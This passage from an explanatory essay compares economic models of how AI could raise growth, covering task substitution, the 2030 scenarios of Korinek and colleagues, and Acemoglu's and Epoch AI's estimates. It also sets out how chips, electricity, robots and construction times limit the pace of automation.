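| 90 percent | Yes | 10 times | 27 times | 100 times |
| 90 percent | No | No gain | 2.7 times | 10 times |

If σ were 1 or more, there would be no limit, because people could make up for any scarce task with more of the free ones.

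### Weak links over the long run

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, think tasks are hard to substitute for one another and set σ at 0.3. They calculate that if machines could do half of all paid work in unlimited quantities, and nothing else in the economy changed, output would rise by only 18 percent. That work accounts for a third of GDP, and the other two thirds would limit output.

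The result depends heavily on the assumption that displaced workers don't move to other jobs. If they all took up the remaining jobs and did them equally well, the labour in those jobs would double, and the same equation would give a gain of about 48 percent. How quickly automation raises output therefore depends partly on how quickly people can change occupation.

Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in several industries and estimate when machines took them over. They conclude that since 1950 machines in American business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They also find that if businesses had stopped handing more tasks to machines in 1950, at least 87 percent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost. They rightly call their use of ChatGPT's estimates "heroic", because if the true pace of automation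 was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap in yearly improvement shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1.

Their model of the future adds a feedback loop. Automation raises output, some of the output pays for research, and research produces better machines, which can take over more tasks. If machines keep improving as they have in business generally, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be at a constant growth rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. In the model, income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people always have to do some essential task. Infinite income is impossible, so limits outside the model would take over before then.

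Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks this idea explains most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers. But people who expect rapid change can accept Jones's arithmetic and still expect the weak links to disappear soon. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, expects automation to come earlier than in any of Jones's scenarios, and so predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Jones and Tonetti base their automation speeds on past machines, none of which could learn a new job, so their results can't rule this out.

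### Three scenarios for 2030

Jones also co-wrote the most detailed recent study of the next few years, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). It works out what different assumptions about AI imply for the US economy up to 2030. The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to Anthropic, published the paper in September 2026. Anthropic has an interest in how people see AI's future, but the paper gives its assumptions in full and attaches no probabilities to its scenarios.

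The model begins with the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect, m. It multiplies this by d, the share of occasions on which people actually use AI for those tasks. AI may be able to review contracts, for example, while firms use it for only four contracts in ten. The last factor, a, is the gain in productivity each time AI does or helps with a task, expressed as a logarithm. Labour receives 60 percent of national income, so the gain for the whole economy is roughly

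productivity gain ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a

In the substantial scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent by 2030. The table shows the main assumptions, with *a* expressed as a percentage.

| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
| Share of occasions on which people use it for them | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
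| Share of the economy's work done with AI | 4 percent | 12 percent | 30 percent |
| Productivity gain where people use it | 35 percent | 57 percent | 123 percent |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker instead of helping one | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
| New tasks for people per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

To estimate how productivity gains affect jobs, the model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, employ 62 percent of workers. AI doesn't directly affect the other occupations, such as building and cleaning. As AI takes over cognitive tasks, employers need fewer cognitive workers. Those workers' wages fall, but each year only by half the amount needed for everyone to have a job, so employers also lay people off. Many of them have to look for work in the other occupations, where demand and pay are rising. In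 the extreme scenario, changing occupation is about four times as hard as in normal times, because so many people are trying to do it at once.

| Result in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6 percent | +8.3 percent | +32.4 percent |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0 percent | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.7 percent | +2.1 percent | +9.7 percent |
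| Wages in cognitive occupations | – | +0.4 percent | −0.3 percent | −11.5 percent |
| Wages in other occupations | – | +1.1 percent | +5.9 percent | +33.6 percent |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0 percent | 59.4 percent | 56.1 percent | 45.2 percent |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | – | −0.5 percent | −3.9 percent | −21.5 percent |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9 percent | 2.9 percent | 4.5 percent | 17.9 percent |
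| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8 percent | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 11.9 percent |

GDP rises by more than productivity because AI makes investment more profitable, so firms add buildings, machines and chips. In the substantial scenario, this extra capital accounts for about five of the eight percentage points of additional GDP. If capital were harder to add, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario could be 21 percent instead of 32. In the extreme scenario, workers as a group would earn about as much as they would without AI, and nearly all the gain would go to the owners of capital.

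How the harm to cognitive workers would divide between lower pay and unemployment is less certain than its total size. In the extreme scenario, if wages adjusted immediately, cognitive pay would be 42 percent lower than without AI, but only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If wages hardly adjusted, 24 percent of them would be unemployed.

This model assumes the speed of adoption rather than predicting it. Keeping the extreme scenario's capabilities but assuming the modest scenario's adoption cuts the productivity gain from about 14 percent to about 5 percent, by the simple formula above. Since the model uses m and d only multiplied together, it can give the same answer for weak AI that is widely used as for powerful AI that is little used. It therefore can't show whether missing abilities or slow organisations are holding AI back.

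All three scenarios also assume AI will spread quickly by historical standards. They start in mid-2026 with people using AI on 10 percent of the occasions when it could help. If the paper's S-shaped curves continued past 2030, that share would reach 90 percent after about 6 years in the extreme scenario, 9 in the substantial one and 19 in the modest one. Electric motors took about 31 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of the power in American factories. Someone who expects AI to spread at that pace should therefore expect a smaller rise in output than in the modest scenario, unless AI turns out to be more capable than that scenario assumes.

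On the other hand, the starting point may be too low. It implies that AI is involved in 1.4 percent of the economy's work, whereas surveys find that it assists in about 6 percent of US work hours. The two figures measure different things, but Korinek and colleagues call one of their starting figures conservative.

They also surveyed 10,980 American adults and put the answers into the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI. The survey shows which scenario the public finds plausible, but it is weak evidence about which one will happen.

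The extreme scenario isn't an upper limit. The model leaves out advances in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. It also leaves out most of the feedback from AI improving AI, so it can't produce the explosive growth that some other models do.

### Why other estimates are so far apart

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects AI to raise US productivity by a total of 0.71 percent over ten years (Shenk 2026, *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*). He distinguishes easy tasks, which have a clear measure of success and a simple way to achieve it, from hard ones such as diagnosing a cough or teaching teenagers. He expects AI to contribute little to hard tasks, and so to affect only about 5 percent of output. To raise productivity by 0.71 percent, AI would have to cut the cost of that work by an average of about 14 percent.

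Shenk contrasts this with a scenario by Anton Korinek in which GDP grows by 18 percent a year. Shenk calls the difference 25-fold, but that compares a ten-year total with an annual rate. The annual rates differ by a factor of about 250.

Acemoglu published his estimate in 2024, before AI agents could do hours of work alone, and 5 percent now looks low. The modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues reaches the same 0.7 percent productivity gain by 2030, in less than half the time. Still, economists at official institutions also expect small effects. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (Cunningham, 2025) lists forecasts that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, from OECD economists, and 0.29 points, from the European Central Bank. It also lists a forecast of 30 points from the research group Epoch AI.

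Epoch AI's figure comes from its model of AI and growth, *GATE* (2025). Investment buys chips and research. Some of the computing power goes toward increasing the share of tasks AI can do, until it can do them all, and the rest runs "digital workers" on the tasks it can already do. The model has weak links too, since its tasks are hard to substitute for one another. But its standard settings let displaced workers move to other tasks immediately and at no cost, and an imaginary planner with perfect foresight decides how much to invest.

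Today, adding machines can't sustain rapid growth for long, because extra machines soon need extra people to run them. Once AI can do every task, society can add labour by building more machines. Suppose every $100 of chips, robots and buildings produces $80 of output a year, society reinvests half of that output, and $10 of equipment wears out. The stock of equipment then grows by $30, or 30 percent a year, and so does output. The growth rate depends heavily on the assumed figures. If the same $100 of equipment produced only $30 a year, growth would be 5 percent.

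With its default settings, the model projected world growth of 23 percent in 2027, according to the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. That now looks very unlikely, as even the US economy, with its AI investment boom, was growing at about 4 percent in late 2026. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* says that the model's planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, 50 times the $500 billion announced for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Real investors don't know whether AI will automate everything, and they can't collect all the benefits if it does. The model is more useful for estimating what ideal investment could achieve than for forecasting growth.

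| Estimate | Work that AI takes on | Ease of substitution (σ) | What slows the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | About 5 percent of output in ten years | Matters little at this scale | Most tasks are too hard for AI | 0.71 percent more productivity in ten years |
| Jones and Tonetti, business as usual | More tasks at roughly the historical pace | 0.3 | Remaining human tasks | 2.5 percent growth by 2075 |
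| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 30 percent of work by 2030 | 0.5 | Limited capital and slow job changes | 15.4 percent growth in 2030 |
| *GATE*, default | Eventually everything | Below 1 | Cost of adding chips and equipment quickly | 23 percent growth in 2027 |

The share of work that AI can do causes most of the gap. Substitution between tasks matters a great deal when AI does most tasks but not all of them. If AI does 90 percent, output can rise to at most 10 times its original level with fixed proportions, and 100 times with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5. If AI does only 5 percent, the limits are 1.05 and 1.11 times. If it does everything, substitution no longer matters because no unautomated tasks remain to limit output.

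Adjustment costs determine how quickly the economy can approach those limits. In *GATE*, an economy can add equipment quickly, but the faster it expands, the more each unit costs. For example, with a plausible-looking setting of two years, adding 10 percent to the stock of equipment in a year raises the price of the new equipment 10 percent above normal, while doubling the stock in a year doubles the price.

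### How many AI workers could the chips run?

AI workers need chips, and there is a limited supply of those. A rough estimate of how many the available chips could run divides the computing power in use by the amount each worker needs. It rests on these assumptions:

- The world has 30 million AI chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, which can do about 10^15 operations a second.
- Companies use half of them to run AI and the other half to develop it.
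- The chips that run AI achieve 20 percent of their maximum speed, because they spend much of their time moving data.

Together these give 3 × 10^21 useful operations a second. The number of operations one AI worker needs is much less certain. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, with two operations per parameter, needs 2 × 10^13 operations a second to process 100 tokens a second. A larger model, or one that tries ten approaches at once, might need ten times as many. One common guess for the human brain is 10^15 operations a second.

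| Operations per second for one AI worker | AI workers running at once | Equivalent number of people working 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^13 | 150 million | 630 million |
| 2 × 10^14 | 15 million | 63 million |
| 10^15 | 3 million | 13 million |

The last column is higher because an AI can work all 168 hours of the week. It assumes that an hour of AI work is worth an hour of human work, which is not yet true in most jobs. The world has about 3.5 billion workers, so in the middle case today's chips could do the work of about 2 percent of them. That would be enough to transform a few occupations but not the whole economy.

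If the number of chips doubled every year, AI in the middle case could match the human workforce in about six years. Better software could shorten that time. *GATE* cites studies finding that the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard halves every 9 to 16 months. If the power needed to run an AI worker also halved every year, it would take about three years instead. A shortage of chips could therefore delay a rapid transformation by several years, but it wouldn't easily explain a delay of several decades.

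The number of chips needed is a bigger problem than their price. At $30,000 each, the chips to do the work of one full-time worker would cost about $7,000 in the middle case, far less than a year's pay for an office worker in a rich country. Data centres and power would add to that cost.

Electricity could become a tighter limit. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, 30 million chips would use about 370 terawatt-hours a year, a little over 1 percent of the world's electricity. At the same efficiency, running enough AI workers to match 3.5 billion people would take about a third of the world's electricity. If the power each AI worker needs halved every year, that share would fall to about 4 percent after three years. The speed of the transition therefore depends on whether efficiency improves faster than companies add AI workers, and on how fast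 utilities can build power stations and lines.

### Work that needs a body

Computer chips alone can't do physical work such as laying bricks or lifting patients. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* acknowledges that its model assumes AI can replace people at every task without extra equipment, when in practice AI would probably need robots and other machines.

If AI did all the work of the cognitive occupations, which employ about 62 percent of American workers, output could rise to at most 2.7 times its current level by the simplest formula (1 / 0.376). Reaching that limit would require every manager and clerk to become good at physical work, and buildings and machinery to keep pace. If this happened in ten years, growth would average about 10 percent a year. AI without robots could therefore still cause an unprecedented boom, but it would end once all the displaced workers had moved to physical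 jobs.

Robots could lift that limit, but there are few of them. Factories around the world had about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, most of them fixed arms, and installed about 540,000 that year. If annual production doubled every year, manufacturers would need about 11 years to make a billion robots. They would need less time if they could convert car factories, as the United States did to make aircraft in the Second World War. The robots would also have to be capable of the jobs, and rewiring an old house is much harder for a robot than welding the same joint all day.

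### Could AI and robots build more of themselves?

People who expect explosive growth think robots could escape these limits by building more robots, along with the chip factories and power stations they need. Industry can't double every year today, partly because the supply of workers doesn't. If robots did all the work, each new batch would help make the next. AI could also improve the designs, making each generation cheaper to build.

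Suppose robots and their factories could produce equipment worth as much as they are in a year, and their owners reinvested all of it. If new equipment started work immediately, the stock of equipment would double about every eight months. But factories take time to build. TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and started large-scale production there in late 2024.

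With a construction time of D years, the growth rate g solves

g = b × e^(−gD)

where b is the amount of new equipment that each unit of working equipment produces per year. If b is 1 and D is three years, g is about 0.35 and the stock doubles every two years. Making robots twice as productive would shorten this only to about a year and a half, because most of the delay is in construction. Still, doubling every two years would be far faster than any economy has ever grown. Construction times alone therefore limit the speed of an industrial explosion without preventing one.

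AI could also shorten construction times. Robots could work at night, and better planning could prevent some delays. But concrete would still have to set, and engineers would have to test new equipment. The first rounds would be the slowest, because people would still do much of the building and the robots would depend on ordinary suppliers. Utilities already wait years for large transformers and gas turbines. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it would have to expand before chipmakers could.

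Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, cite the economist Ben Jones, who finds that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would hold back innovation even if AI's intelligence were unlimited. For example, a robot company could simulate a million designs in a day and still need months of testing to learn which joints wear out.

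Robots can't manufacture more land or ore, and whether this stops growth again depends on how easily producers can substitute other inputs. *GATE* allows for a fixed resource but assumes that other inputs can partly replace it. If the resource had a weight of 10 percent in production, ten times as much of everything else would still raise output about eightfold. If producers needed the resource in fixed proportion to other inputs, the same expansion would add nothing. Manufacturers can often replace copper with aluminium and get more metal from poorer ore by using more energy, so most scarce materials would probably slow the expansion well before they stopped it.
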